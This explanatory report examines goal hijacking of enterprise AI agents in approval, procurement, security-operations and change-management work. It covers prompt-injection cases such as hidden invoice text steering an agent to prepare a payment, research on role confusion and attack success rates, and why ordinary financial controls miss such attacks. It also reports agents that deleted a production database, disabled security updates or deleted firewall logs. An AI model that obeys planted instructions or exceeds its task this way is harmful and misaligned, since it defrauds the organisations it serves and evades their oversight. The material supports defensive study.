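# Goal hijacking of enterprise automation agents in approval, procurement and security workflows

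## What these agents do and what it means to hijack their goal

Goal hijacking is an attack that makes an AI agent plan and act to serve the attacker's aim instead of its assigned task. An agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling software tools. Companies use agents to approve requests, buy goods, investigate security alerts and change IT systems. These enterprise automation agents read a lot of text written by people outside the company, and they have permissions inside it. An attacker who gets an agent to read the right text may obtain a payment or a system change without breaking into any system.

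The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes lists of software risks, gave the attack a standard name in December 2025. "Agent Goal Hijack" is the first entry, ASI01, in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications (OWASP, 2025). In May 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Its examples of what organisations might hand to an agent include tasks that hardly fit that description, such as approving payments and patching every device in a company.

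### How an agent works

An agent keeps working after the point where a chatbot would return an answer and stop. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, describes a system that interprets instructions, tracks its state, observes its surroundings, selects an action and uses the outcome to decide what to do next.

A company might use an agent to check supplier invoices, giving it standing instructions and a trigger, such as a new email in the finance inbox. When an email arrives, the software around the model assembles the context, which is the text the model works from. The context contains the instructions, the email with its attachment, and descriptions of the available tools. The model then produces a plan, or just a next step, such as looking up the purchase order. It cannot do the lookup itself, so it writes a request to use a tool, and conventional software executes the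 request under the agent's own account and permissions. The software adds the result to the context, and the model uses it to choose the next step. This repeats until the task is finished or a limit stops it.

The model receives the instructions, the supplier's email and the database result together as text. According to *Agent goal hijack*, a training page from the software security company Snyk, the model has no reliable built-in way to tell instructions from task data. Each result feeds the next decision, so a sentence in an attachment that the agent opens at the start can affect the payment at the end. Many agents also store notes for later use, which makes them vulnerable to memory poisoning, where an attacker plants false content in an agent's memory to affect later tasks.

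### Four kinds of work

An approval agent handles expense claims, refunds, applications from new suppliers or requests for access to a system. It reads the request, any attachments, the company's policy and often the history of similar cases. Outsiders write much of this material. Customers open refund tickets, prospective suppliers fill in their own forms, and the receipt behind an expense claim comes from a shop or hotel. An employee can count as an outsider too, since the person who asks for access has no authority to grant it. The agent can approve, refuse, ask for more information or pass the case to a human, and in some set-ups an approval releases the money or the access directly. In an example from the agencies' guidance, few steps separate a customer's support ticket from account data and money, because the agent that triages tickets can call internal tools for account information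 and works alongside agents that handle billing and refunds.

Procurement agents are even more exposed, because suppliers write most of what they read, such as quotes, catalogues, emails, draft contracts, delivery notes and invoices. The agent may be able to raise purchase orders, write to vendors, amend contracts and approve payments. In the agencies' illustration, an organisation gives its procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contract files, and reviews those permissions only once, at launch. An attacker then compromises a minor tool connected to the agent and uses it to change contracts and approve payments that an ordinary user could not. The guidance calls this pattern a confused deputy, an old computer security term for a program with legitimate authority that is induced to use it on behalf of someone who lacks it.

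A security operations centre, or SOC, is the team and systems that watch for attacks on an organisation and respond to them. Agents there read alerts, logs, suspicious files and reported emails, so they routinely read text written by attackers. Attackers write the phishing emails, and a log can record the web address a visitor requested or the username somebody tried to log in with. Depending on its permissions, the agent can close an alert or escalate it, search other systems, block an address, disable an account or cut a machine off from the network. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a slide deck by the co-lead of OWASP's agent list, describes a possible failure in which a detection agent mistakes harmless traffic for a coordinated attack. Other agents accept the alert as authoritative and run automated playbooks (prepared sequences of response steps), and the organisation ends up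 shutting down or isolating its own services. Wrongly closing an alert also does damage, though it is less noticeable.

Change management is how an organisation proposes, reviews, approves and records changes to its IT systems. A change-management agent reads change requests, tickets, source code, monitoring data and software vendors' release notes. Vendors write the release notes, and anyone can submit problem reports and proposed code to public software projects. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications (2026)*, Shah's summary for the security company Aikido, describes a weakness that the company's researchers found in certain automated workflows on the code-hosting platforms GitHub and GitLab, which put text from such submissions straight into the prompts of AI tools. Change-management agents can also edit configurations, merge code, install updates, restart services and delete files. The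 agencies describe a hypothetical patching agent with broad write access. When an insider who is not in the IT group asks it in one message to install a security patch and delete firewall logs, the agent does both because its permissions cover both.

Except for the weakness that Shah describes, these cases were invented for teaching. They show that a single agent can both hold the permissions and read the outside text, as the attack requires, but they don't show how often a real agent would comply.

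### Prompt injection and goal hijacking

Prompt injection is text that a model treats as an instruction even though its writer has no authority to instruct it. In direct prompt injection, the attacker addresses the model, as the insider does with the patching agent. In indirect prompt injection, the text is in material the agent reads while working, such as an email, invoice, ticket or log. OWASP's *LLM01*, the prompt injection entry in its older list for language models, makes the same distinction between direct manipulation and external sources that an attacker controls. The indirect form matters more for companies because the attacker needs neither an account nor direct contact with the agent.

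Prompt injection is one way to hijack an agent's goal. Usage is not settled, and NIST, the US standards institute, treats the two as the same when it writes of "agent hijacking, also known as indirect prompt injection". It is more useful to distinguish them, because an injection can fail if the model ignores it, and an agent's goal can also be hijacked in other ways, such as through poisoned memory or a forged message from another agent.

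OWASP's list of agent risks gives goal hijacking a separate entry. The definition slide in Sotiropoulos's deck, labelled "Release Candidate", describes attackers who "manipulate an agent's natural-language input to affect and alter its intended goals". It lists stolen data, manipulated outputs and hijacked workflows as consequences. The deck later describes a hijacked agent more plainly as one that "gets steered toward someone else's objectives". Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) cite EchoLeak as a real case in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, the post that launched the list. In that exploit, an email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak a company's data.

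Academic definitions are similar. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) describes an adversary who redirects an agent toward an attacker-controlled or unintended goal. It adds that the corrupted objective can spread through planning, delegation and action while the agent's reasoning stays internally coherent. For a reviewer, a sensible explanation from the agent is therefore weak evidence that it was following its intended goal.

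The most usable version comes from *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026), which turns ASI01 into a rule for auditors with three conditions:

- the agent's goal departs from the original request or widens its scope;
- the departure traces back to an untrusted external input, poisoned memory or an unauthenticated message from another agent;
- the agent's later decisions and actions follow from the altered goal.

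Snyk's teaching example meets all three conditions, even though the agent does not send any money. A fictional company tells its agent to review incoming invoices and flag anything unusual for a human. Someone posing as a known vendor emails an invoice with extra text that a human reader does not see. This attachment changes the agent's goal from flagging odd invoices to getting this one paid, which departs from the company's request. The agent then acts on the new goal by drafting a recommendation to pay and filling in a payment request in the finance system.

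This rule is hard to apply to approval work. Suppose an agent has the task of approving valid expense claims, and planted text leads it to treat an invalid claim as valid. Its written goal has not changed, because it is still approving claims that it classes as valid. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of agent failures, would still count this as goal hijacking, because its definition covers attacker-supplied content that redirects the agent's objective, decisions or action path. This broader definition suits business procedures better, because an agent's whole job may be a single decision, and an attacker who controls that decision controls the whole job.

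Experiments report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent did what the attacker wanted. Each study sets its own criterion for success, so one that counts a changed plan will report a higher rate than one that counts only completed payments.

### What goal hijacking is not

Agents can do harm without an attacker. Sotiropoulos cites the coding platform Replit, where an agent made up a maintenance task for itself and deleted a production database. The agencies' guidance gives a milder example, in which an agent told to maximise a system's uptime disables security updates because they require restarts. Both agents acted against their owners' wishes, but no outside text caused them to. An investigator often cannot tell from the damage alone whether an agent was hijacked, and can settle the question only by tracing the change in its behaviour to its source. In the SOC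 example, Sotiropoulos says the false alert could come from a model error or be injected, and the shutdown looks the same either way. Gradual drift can also be the work of an attacker. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026), which covers attacks on the open-source agent OpenClaw, describes hijacks that pull a task away from the user's objective little by little.

Credential theft differs from goal hijacking because the attacker acts under the agent's name without changing its goal. Agents identify themselves to other systems with secret keys or tokens, and the agencies warn that attackers can steal these where organisations never change them, share them among several agents or protect them badly. The two attacks can look alike in the logs, since every action is recorded under the agent's identity. Replacing the keys shuts out a thief but doesn't stop a hijacked agent, which would carry on with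 the new ones. Real attacks may combine the two. In the agencies' procurement example, the attacker inherits the agent's access through a compromised tool and also sends the agent crafted requests.

Prompt injection can also manipulate an answer without leading to any action. If planted text on a web page makes an assistant summarise a product too favourably, the injection has succeeded, but the agent has not carried out anyone's plan. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* likewise says that the key risk in goal hijacking is more than a wrong response.

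The boundary is less clear when a person acts on the agent's answer. OWASP has a separate category, Human-Agent Trust Exploitation, for cases in which somebody relies on misleading output and takes the harmful step themselves. In Sotiropoulos's example, a poisoned memory entry leads a finance assistant to vouch for a fraudulent supplier payment, which an employee then approves. This is almost the same as Snyk's invoice story, except that Snyk's agent had already begun to act by preparing the payment. *The Agent Incident Registry* allows several codes for one record, so it doesn't have to choose between the categories. Counts of hijackings from different sources will probably classify such cases differently.

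### The controls already in place

None of these procedures was safe before agents arrived. Companies have long had to deal with dishonest suppliers, careless clerks and administrators who exceed their authority, and they built controls for the purpose:

- Access rights determine which systems and records an account can reach. Under the principle of least privilege, a person or program gets only the access its task needs.
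- Spending limits cap what an account can commit without further approval.
- Separation of duties divides a sensitive process so that no single person or program can complete it alone. Whoever registers a new supplier, for instance, cannot also release payments to it.
- Invoice matching compares an invoice with the purchase order and the record of goods received, and holds the payment if they disagree.
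- Change review puts a proposed system change before someone other than its author.
- Audit logs record which account did what, and when.

Some of these apply easily to agents. For example, the agencies recommend that developers split an agent system into separate roles for coordinating, reading and acting, with clear boundaries between them.

Together the controls define a valid workflow, a sequence of steps that the company's systems permit and record as normal. They were designed mainly to catch steps outside that workflow, but a hijacked agent may take only permitted steps. Deciding whether a permitted step is also proper requires the authorization context: who asks, who approves, which resource, which action, which recipient and for what purpose. An access check typically uses the account, the action and the resource, but not the purpose, which is what the attacker has changed.

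### Kinds of evidence

Judging whether this is a serious danger for companies requires several kinds of evidence. Theory about how language models process text can explain why planted instructions work and whether better training is likely to end the problem. Analysis of controls traces a hijacked action through access checks, spending limits and logs to identify which of them could stop it in principle. Laboratory experiments measure how often an agent complies with planted text in a simulated company, under conditions the researchers chose.

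A demonstration against a commercial product shows only whether a system that companies use could be redirected at least once in the configuration the researchers tested, not how often this happens. Incident records and surveys cover what has happened outside the laboratory, but they miss attacks that nobody noticed. *The Agent Incident Registry* labels its entries by the kind of evidence, for instance as a research demo or a responsible disclosure (a flaw that its finder reports so that the vendor can fix it). It assigns OWASP codes to all 451 records within the scope of the OWASP list, but cautions that the codes do not estimate real-world risk.

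Expert rankings are weaker evidence than their prominence suggests, because they reflect professional worry, which may be well founded, rather than a count of attacks. When OWASP updated its list for language models in August 2026, practitioners ranked prompt injection first for the third year running, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* noted that few incidents had been recorded. Tests of defences measure how far a protection lowers the attack success rate and how much useful work the agent can still do with it switched on.

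## Why language models follow instructions found in data

A human clerk gets instructions from a manager and invoices from suppliers, and easily tells them apart. An agent's model gets both in one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), along with its own earlier output, and writes its reply by repeatedly predicting the next token.

The software around the model does track where each piece of text came from, and it inserts tags that give each piece a role, such as system, user or tool. Outsiders cannot produce the genuine tags, because the software turns any imitation in an email into ordinary text. Developers also train the model to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the system's instructions outrank the user's and text from tools is treated as information rather than as instructions. The sequence therefore contains all the information the model needs to tell an instruction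 from an invoice, but nothing guarantees that the model will use it, because the model only learned the hierarchy in training and processes the supplier's text with the same computation as the company's.

### The comparison with databases

Databases once had a similar-looking flaw, called SQL injection. Many websites built their database commands by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, so a visitor who typed part of a command could get the database to run it. Parameterised queries fix this. The programmer sends the command with gaps and supplies the visitor's input separately. The database treats that input as a value whatever it contains, so the fix doesn't depend on anyone recognising an attack.

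David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned in December 2025 that it is "very possible" prompt injection will never be totally mitigated in the way SQL injection can be. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, he argues that a language model has no separate categories of data and instruction, because "there is only ever 'next token'". In his view, detectors, special training and markings around untrusted text all try to impose a distinction that the technology lacks. He suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" and reducing the likelihood and impact of attacks. Where a company cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he says, a language model may be the wrong tool.

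This is a hedged expert judgement, and David C offers no proof or measurement for it. OpenAI expressed much the same view that month, writing that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and comparing it to scams (Fortune, 2025).

Parameterised queries also depend on the programmer knowing in advance which part is the command, and an agent's inputs do not divide so neatly into commands and data. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) points out that no message is inherently an instruction or data, since the same tool reply can be information in one context and a directive in another. A supplier's email may ask for a corrected purchase order or a later delivery date, and an agent that ignored all such requests would be useless for procurement.

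### The role-confusion account

The shared sequence explains why a model can mistake data for an instruction, but not why it obeys one planted sentence and ignores another. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) hypothesizes that models infer who is speaking from how the text sounds, and that this inference overrides the role tag. The inference and the tag agree in ordinary use, but under this hypothesis, a model gives planted text the user's authority when it sounds like a user.

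A model can resist a command found in data in two ways. It can recognize that the command is inside a web page and therefore has no authority, which would work however the command is worded. Or it can match the command to attacks it saw in training, which fails when the attack is new. An observer who sees only the refusal can't tell which happened.

Ye and colleagues therefore measured the model's internal state. They wrapped identical passages of neutral web text in each of five role tags. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the numbers a model computes for each token, to predict the tag. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the tags. In a conversation about gardening with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, the probe gave the model's own reasoning an 85% average probability of being reasoning. The figure was 83% after the researchers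 deleted every tag, and 85% after they retagged the whole conversation as user text. Tests on text from 200 real conversations showed the same pattern in four models. User-style text that carried the tool tag still scored 76–88% as user text.

Two experiments connected these scores to behaviour. In the first, text was planted to get the model to answer harmful requests. The text imitated the model's own reasoning, which a model normally treats as a conclusion it has already reached. When another model reworded the text to remove its characteristic style while keeping the argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Over 626 attempts, the success rate rose from 9% where the probe detected the least confusion to 90% where it detected the most.

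The second experiment is closer to an enterprise agent. An agent with access to a file of secrets had to summarise a web page that contained a command to send the file out. The researchers kept the command fixed and varied the text around it. Across 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the probe scored the command as least like user text and 70% when it scored it as most like user text. The probe calculated these scores from the input alone, before the model had written anything.

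The rewording result is good causal evidence, since little changed except the style. The agent result is weaker evidence because the surrounding text could have affected compliance in some other way, although the pattern held after the researchers controlled for the role that this text declared. The probe comparisons cover four models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. In a later write-up, Ye and colleagues report that the leading closed models can now mostly resist imitated reasoning. They suspect that these models have learned to distrust reasoning that sounds unlike their own but still do not perceive roles correctly.

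### Is the failure one of perception?

Later work complicates the hypothesis. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) gave two small open models the same command in two settings, once as something to carry out and once as part of a note to summarise. The models encoded the difference, since a probe could tell the settings apart with an AUROC of about 0.92 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), even when the researchers reversed the link between quotation marks and role that the probe had seen in training.

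The researchers then altered this signal inside one of the models, Qwen-2.5-7B, while it was choosing between two tools. Changes in layers 8 to 16 never altered the choice, although the signal was already readable there. Changes in layers 18 to 22 reversed 82–98% of the choices. A model can therefore hold the right information in layers where that information has little influence on the action. This result is compatible with that of Ye and colleagues, because their planted text imitated a trusted speaker and these commands did not imitate anyone. An agent may follow planted text because imitation has corrupted the signal, or because the signal is intact but does not determine what the agent does.

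*Position, Role or Label?* (2026) analysed 1.9 million replies from 14 open-weight models that had received conflicting instructions. The order of the instructions and the boundaries between messages, as well as role, affected which instruction the models followed. When a single message contained two conflicting lines, every model followed the first in most of the replies that followed one or the other. The instructions were short and artificial, so the result may not carry over to long business documents. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) compared how eight models handled conflicts between system and user instructions. Some favoured the system, some favoured the user, and for others the channel made no difference.

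*Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of why models rely on style and formatting to identify who is speaking. The correct rule is to find the last genuine message boundary and read the role given there, which a transformer (the type of neural network behind these models) needs only two layers to do. But in ordinary training conversations, the boundary, formatting and style all indicate the same speaker. A model that relies on style therefore does as well as one that follows the correct rule, so training doesn't favor the correct rule. The two methods give different results only when an attacker makes the cues disagree.

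Edelman and colleagues tested this by giving recent models the same requests in two ways, from the user and in planted text that impersonated the user. In AgentDojo, a simulated workplace for testing agents, GPT-5.4 carried out 47.8% of the planted requests and 49.8% of the real ones, and Claude Opus 5 carried out 29.7% and 28.6%. The planted text therefore had about as much authority as the user with these models. However, the test favoured the attacker because it omitted the filtering that some tools apply to such text.

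Edelman and colleagues trained one copy of the open model Qwen3.5-27B to resist misleading content and another to resist misleading structure. Each copy did very well on new examples of the kind it was trained on, but showed little or no improvement on the other kind. They accept that such training may entirely solve this type of attack in future models, but call the approach brittle. They see the weakness as a failure to generalise, which would make it less permanent than David C's argument suggests.

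### Proofs about the architecture

In *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) try to prove that it is impossible to guarantee that rewording or re-encoding outside text, without changing its meaning, will never change a decision such as whether to authorise a tool.

Pant and colleagues first consider whether a model can tell where a piece of text came from. A model starts by turning each token into a list of numbers, and the same token gets the same numbers whether the company or an attacker wrote it. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the best possible classifier of a text's source errs with probability ½(1 − TV), where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of internal representations are. TV is 0 when the sets are identical and 1 when they do not overlap, so any overlap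 leaves some error. They then show that outside text enters the computation that selects the agent's action, as it must if the agent is to use the text. Finally, the same meaning can be encoded in endless ways, and training can cover only some of them.

The proof establishes the overlap for single tokens but assumes it for the representations that a model builds in context, which matter for its decisions. Measurements on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, are consistent with the assumption. The last part of the proof is also weaker than the word "impossible" suggests, because it shows only that good behaviour on the training examples doesn't guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. It doesn't show that a given model will fail. When Pant and colleagues tried five attack techniques on two small models, both models refused every time.

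The theorem does not apply to systems that enforce the separation by construction, for instance with separate encoders for trusted and untrusted text, or with an external program that decides which tool calls to allow. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves a similar result about wrappers that rewrite prompts before they reach the model. If a wrapper treats similar prompts similarly and leaves safe ones unchanged, it cannot make every output safe. The proof does not cover output filters or human review.

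### The argument from context

A model that correctly identifies who wrote each sentence could still pay a fraudulent refund. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email that requests a travel refund and mentions that the department head has approved it. Identifying the claimant as the writer does not tell the agent whether the approval happened.

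Their argument draws on contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, which judges a flow of information by the norms of its setting. They extend it from disclosing information to taking actions. It has four premises:

1. Whether an action is appropriate depends on its context: who asks, who receives the result, whose interests are affected, what the action is, and under what authority it happens.
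2. An attacker can supply a false detail that would make the action appropriate if it were true.
3. The agent cannot check every such detail before it has to decide.
4. An agent that sees exactly the same thing in an honest case and a fraudulent one must treat both alike.

From these they conclude that any fixed policy will either let some attacks through or block some legitimate requests.

The opening premise is a philosophical position, adopted without proof. It fits business procedures well because it closely matches the authorization context that an approver is supposed to consider.

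They tested the second premise in a simulation. An automated attacker wrote emails to an assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose user had not authorised it to send anything, and revised them after each failure. The attacker eventually got the assistant to send an email in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with under 1% for unoptimised emails. It knew the assistant's instructions and had up to 45 attempts per scenario, so the 96.7% rate applies to a persistent and well-informed attacker. The successful emails also worked without further revision on three other models, 63% to 93% of the time.

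The third premise is an assumption about the deployment. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect unverifiable claims to become more common as agents gain autonomy, but they say their theorem does not show that every system has such claims.

Only the consequence of the fourth premise is proved. Suppose the agent pays with probability *p* when it sees the refund email. It makes a wrongful payment with probability *p* if the approval is false, and wrongly blocks the refund with probability 1 − *p* if the approval is real. These two error rates add up to 1 whatever the policy, so at least one is 50% or more. Better training can change *p*, but it can't lower the sum of the error rates.

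The proof applies equally to a human clerk who receives the same email and has no way to check it. It no longer applies if the company gives the decision-maker a way to tell the two cases apart, such as a record of approvals that the claimant cannot edit. The "always" in the paper's title therefore holds only where a company lets its agent act on claims that nobody can verify in time.

### Why ordinary requests are harder to reject

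A model can learn to reject a command in an invoice to abandon its task and send out a password file with almost no effect on its normal work, because invoices have no legitimate reason to contain such commands. But dishonest requests to confirm a contract or update a payment date look the same as honest ones, so a model that learned to reject such requests would stop doing its job.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested injection detectors and language models on 4,200 pairs of business emails. The emails in each pair differed in one clause, which in one version claimed that the assistant already had authority to act. Two prompt-injection classifiers told the versions apart little better than chance. They also gave the emails to Llama-3.3-70B and to SecAlign-70B, a version of Llama trained to resist injection. When the user had authorised only reading, Llama sent a reply to 54.0% of the emails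 that claimed authority, and SecAlign to 88.2%. Neither model sent anything when tested on a separate set of 4,300 injections of a more conventional kind.

The neutral emails, which claimed no authority, got nearly as many replies, 49.8% from Llama and 85.1% from SecAlign. Most of the failure was therefore over-eagerness, and false claims of authority added only a few percentage points. Clear instructions can reduce over-eagerness. In another test, an email thread combined a task the user had authorised with an unauthorised message to an outsider. GPT-5.4 sent the message in 34% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. Both stopped entirely once the user stated that external communication needed approval. The same statement reduced the rate for the older GPT-5.2 from 65% to 12%.

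OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible stories. A filter must then detect a lie, often without the context it needs to do so.

### Impossible to guarantee, but how likely?

The best reply to the impossibility argument is that it doesn't establish how often a system will fail. A system with no guarantee might fail every second time or once in ten million. A company would treat those two cases very differently and might accept the lower rate, as banks accept some fraud.

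Training does appear to have made these attacks succeed less often. OpenAI says safety training makes ChatGPT refuse most of the attacks the company knows of that try to extract secrets from it. Florian Tramèr, a computer security researcher at ETH Zürich who was not involved in the role-confusion study, says in *A fundamental flaw leaves LLMs strikingly vulnerable to attack* that "leading models are much harder to prompt-inject now", though he is unsure whether this will be enough.

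A low attack success rate is less reassuring when attackers can try many times. If an attack works once in a thousand attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes a thousand of them has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Emails take little effort to send, and an agent that reads every message in a finance inbox will not treat repeated attempts any differently unless someone has built it to count them.

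None of these theories can predict the rate, because it varies too much with the setting. VentureBeat reported rates from 0% to 78.6% for a single model, Claude Opus 4.6, depending on the environment, the safeguards and the number of attempts. For a company's own agent, the rate would also depend on which claims the agent can check and how many people are trying to deceive it, neither of which can be learned from an analysis of language models.

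## Why a hijacked action can pass access checks, spending limits and audits

In the procurement scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, an agent has broad access, and an attacker uses a compromised tool to make it change contracts and approve payments. The six agencies invented the scenario, so it isn't evidence that such an attack has happened or would work, but it is specific enough to compare with a company's ordinary controls.

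Other agents in the company rely on the procurement agent's output without checking it. The attack triggers no alert. The procurement agent performs every action through its own account, so the logs look legitimate and the company is slow to notice. The agencies mention no spending limit, invoice match or second approver, so it is unclear whether those would have helped.

Their patching scenario, in which an insider gets an agent to delete firewall logs, shows a similar gap in change management. The system confirms that the agent has permission to change those files but doesn't check whether the insider does. Filters for outside text would not help, since the request comes from an employee.

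### The confused deputy

The term confused deputy, which the agencies apply to the procurement case, comes from Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*. Hardy tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its customers used a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, and could name a file to receive debugging output. Tymshare had given the compiler permission to write to any file in the compiler's own directory because it kept usage statistics there.

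The billing records were in the same directory. A user learned the name of the billing file and told the compiler to write its debugging output to that file. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the records because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, even though the user did not.

Hardy blames the compiler's having authority from two sources, its user and its own licence, and "no way to keep them apart". He rejects the idea of having the compiler check the file name, because users had good reasons to send output to other directories, and a list of forbidden files would need an update whenever somebody added a sensitive one. The code was correct when it was written but became wrong when Tymshare extended the compiler's permissions. A company that reviews an agent's access only at launch could miss the same kind of change.

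Tymshare first let programs state which of their two authorities they were using for each request, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a resource and grant the right to use it. Under that design, the user gives the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name. A user who has no capability for the billing file cannot pass one to the compiler.

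The procurement agent is in the same position as the compiler. It has the company's authority to pay and amend, it takes in requests from tools and suppliers, and the finance system checks only the agent's authority. However, the compiler wrote its statistics and its debugging output in separate pieces of code, so a programmer could attach the right authority to each. A language model processes all its text together, so a programmer has no line of code at which to specify whose request it is following. David C thinks developers can only limit the resulting risk, and he passes on a simple rule for doing so, which is that while a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. The rule would stop the procurement attack, but it would also stop the agent from paying a supplier's invoice once it had read it, because the supplier has no authority to make that payment.

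Recent papers use the term in two senses. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) limits it to cases where the agent has access to a resource that the user who started the task does not. In its example, an employee asks for everyone's salaries and the agent queries the personnel database using its own access rights. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) summarizes the problem as "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended" and applies the term to any agent that injected content manipulates into using its authority for an attacker.

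The definition affects which remedy looks sufficient. If agents acted with the permissions of whoever gave them the task, the salary query and the deletion of the firewall logs would both fail. A payment triggered by text in an invoice might still go through, because the finance employee who assigned the task is allowed to pay suppliers.

### What each control tests

The table compares seven common controls with a hijacked action that stays within the agent's permissions.

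| Control | What it tests | Why the hijacked action passes | When it would still catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login | Whether the account's credentials are genuine | The agent uses its own valid credentials | The compromised tool has to log in under its own identity |
| Access rights | Whether this account may do this to this resource | The agent's role covers the action | The role is narrow enough to exclude the action |
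| Spending limit | Whether the amount is below a cap | The payment is below the cap, or the action is a contract change with no amount | The payment is too large, or the cap applies to a running total |
| Separation of duties between agents | Whether a second account agreed | The second agent relies on the first one's output | The second agent checks a record that neither the attacker nor the first agent can change |
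| Invoice matching | Whether order, goods receipt and invoice agree | The agent can alter the order, or the match ignores the bank account | Someone else controls one of the records that the attack contradicts |
| Anomaly detection | Whether the action is unusual | It resembles the agent's normal work | The recipient or amount is unusual, and someone has time to look at the alert |
| Audit log | Nothing at the time; it records what each account did | The entry is accurate and looks routine | Afterwards, if the log also shows what the agent had read and for whom it was working |

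### Login and access rights

A login establishes who is calling, but not whether the call is appropriate. This distinction is central to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources. A valid token (the digital pass that an agent presents to other systems) shows that a request comes from known software, but the permissions attached to the token are usually coarse. A permission to send email, for example, doesn't specify the recipient or the task. According to the review, the access controls that Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer for agents in their clouds have the same limitation. They can restrict which kinds of tool an agent may use, but they don't record which user's task justifies a particular call.

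In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, which requires only reading. One message contains a request for a payment. The agent passes this request to a finance agent without mentioning that the task was read-only. The finance agent has a valid credential for payments, so the payment system accepts the call. The system has identified the caller correctly, but it has no information showing that the request began in an email from a stranger. The existing checks all worked, but the company had none on the message between the two agents, where the read-only restriction was lost.

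Outdated access checks can cause a similar failure. In another of the agencies' scenarios, a customer support agent keeps using authorisation decisions that the system made at start-up. An attacker who has compromised a connected component uses those decisions to reach account functions that should require a new check for every request. Checking each request would catch expired or withdrawn permissions, but it would not have caught the payments in the procurement scenario, because the agent still had every permission it used.

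Of the controls listed, access rights still depend least on recognising an attack. If the summarising agent and every agent it could call had held only read access for that task, the payment would have failed however convincing the email was. It is harder to restrict access this way for an agent whose job is to pay invoices.

### Spending limits and invoice matching

A spending limit checks the amount of a payment but not whether the supplier is the right one, so a £4,000 payment to the wrong supplier can pass, though the limit does cap the loss from each payment. Several payments can each be acceptable and add up to a large loss, so a monthly limit on the total paid to one recipient gives more protection than a limit on single payments. Surapani and colleagues name limits on the combined effect of permitted actions as one of the two main unsolved problems in the field. They focus mainly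 on information, such as an agent that pieces together a secret from records it is allowed to read individually, but payments pose the same difficulty.

Contract changes avoid spending limits because no money moves when the agent makes them. Suppose a company buys 50,000 parts a year at £10 each and a hijacked agent changes the price in the contract to £12. The company pays an extra £100,000 a year through invoices that match the contract.

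Invoice matching is meant to catch this kind of discrepancy. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) lists the classic checks on payments: a master file of approved vendors, independent verification of changed bank details, separation of duties and invoice matching. These all compare a payment with records that the requester doesn't control, a condition that the procurement agent's broad access undermines. If one account can edit the contract, raise the order and approve the payment, a match between the three shows only that the account was consistent.

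The match is useful again when someone other than the agent controls one of the records. If warehouse staff enter deliveries in a system that the agent can only read, a payment for goods that never arrived will fail. An invoice for consulting has less protection because there is no delivery to count. The match also tests only whether the records agree. Zanolini excludes from his study any payment that is correctly formed but should not exist, because it would pass every consistency check. An example would be a payment for real goods that the company doesn't need and that the agent ordered because of planted text.

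### Separation of duties between agents

A company can have one agent prepare a payment and another approve it. The agents use separate accounts, and the payment system records two approvals. Among people, this separation of duties works because the approver can check the payment independently and risks losing their job. An approving agent may have only the information the first agent sent.

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for Australia's industry department, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe how one agent can become another's confused deputy. The first agent lacks a permission, so it asks a second agent that has it, and the second accepts the request as legitimate. They note that this pattern can get around many kinds of process and is not specific to AI, but say language models are especially susceptible because developers generally don't train them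 to question the authority of whoever prompts them. In the procurement scenario, the agents that rely on the procurement agent's output are in the second agent's position.

Two agents may also make the same mistakes. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 350 language models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The evaluation did not cover payment approvals, so it is weak evidence of how often two approving agents would fail together, but it is a reason not to assume that they fail independently. If each agent misses 10% of fraudulent payments, 1% would get past both agents if their errors were independent, and 10% would if their errors were identical.

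What the agents read may matter more than which model they use. In Zanolini's experiments on payment approval, checkers that relied on the same forged document tended to fail together, while checkers with independent records caught the fraud. Which records each agent consults, and who can change them, is therefore a better measure of separation than whether the agents have separate accounts.

### Anomaly detection and rare events

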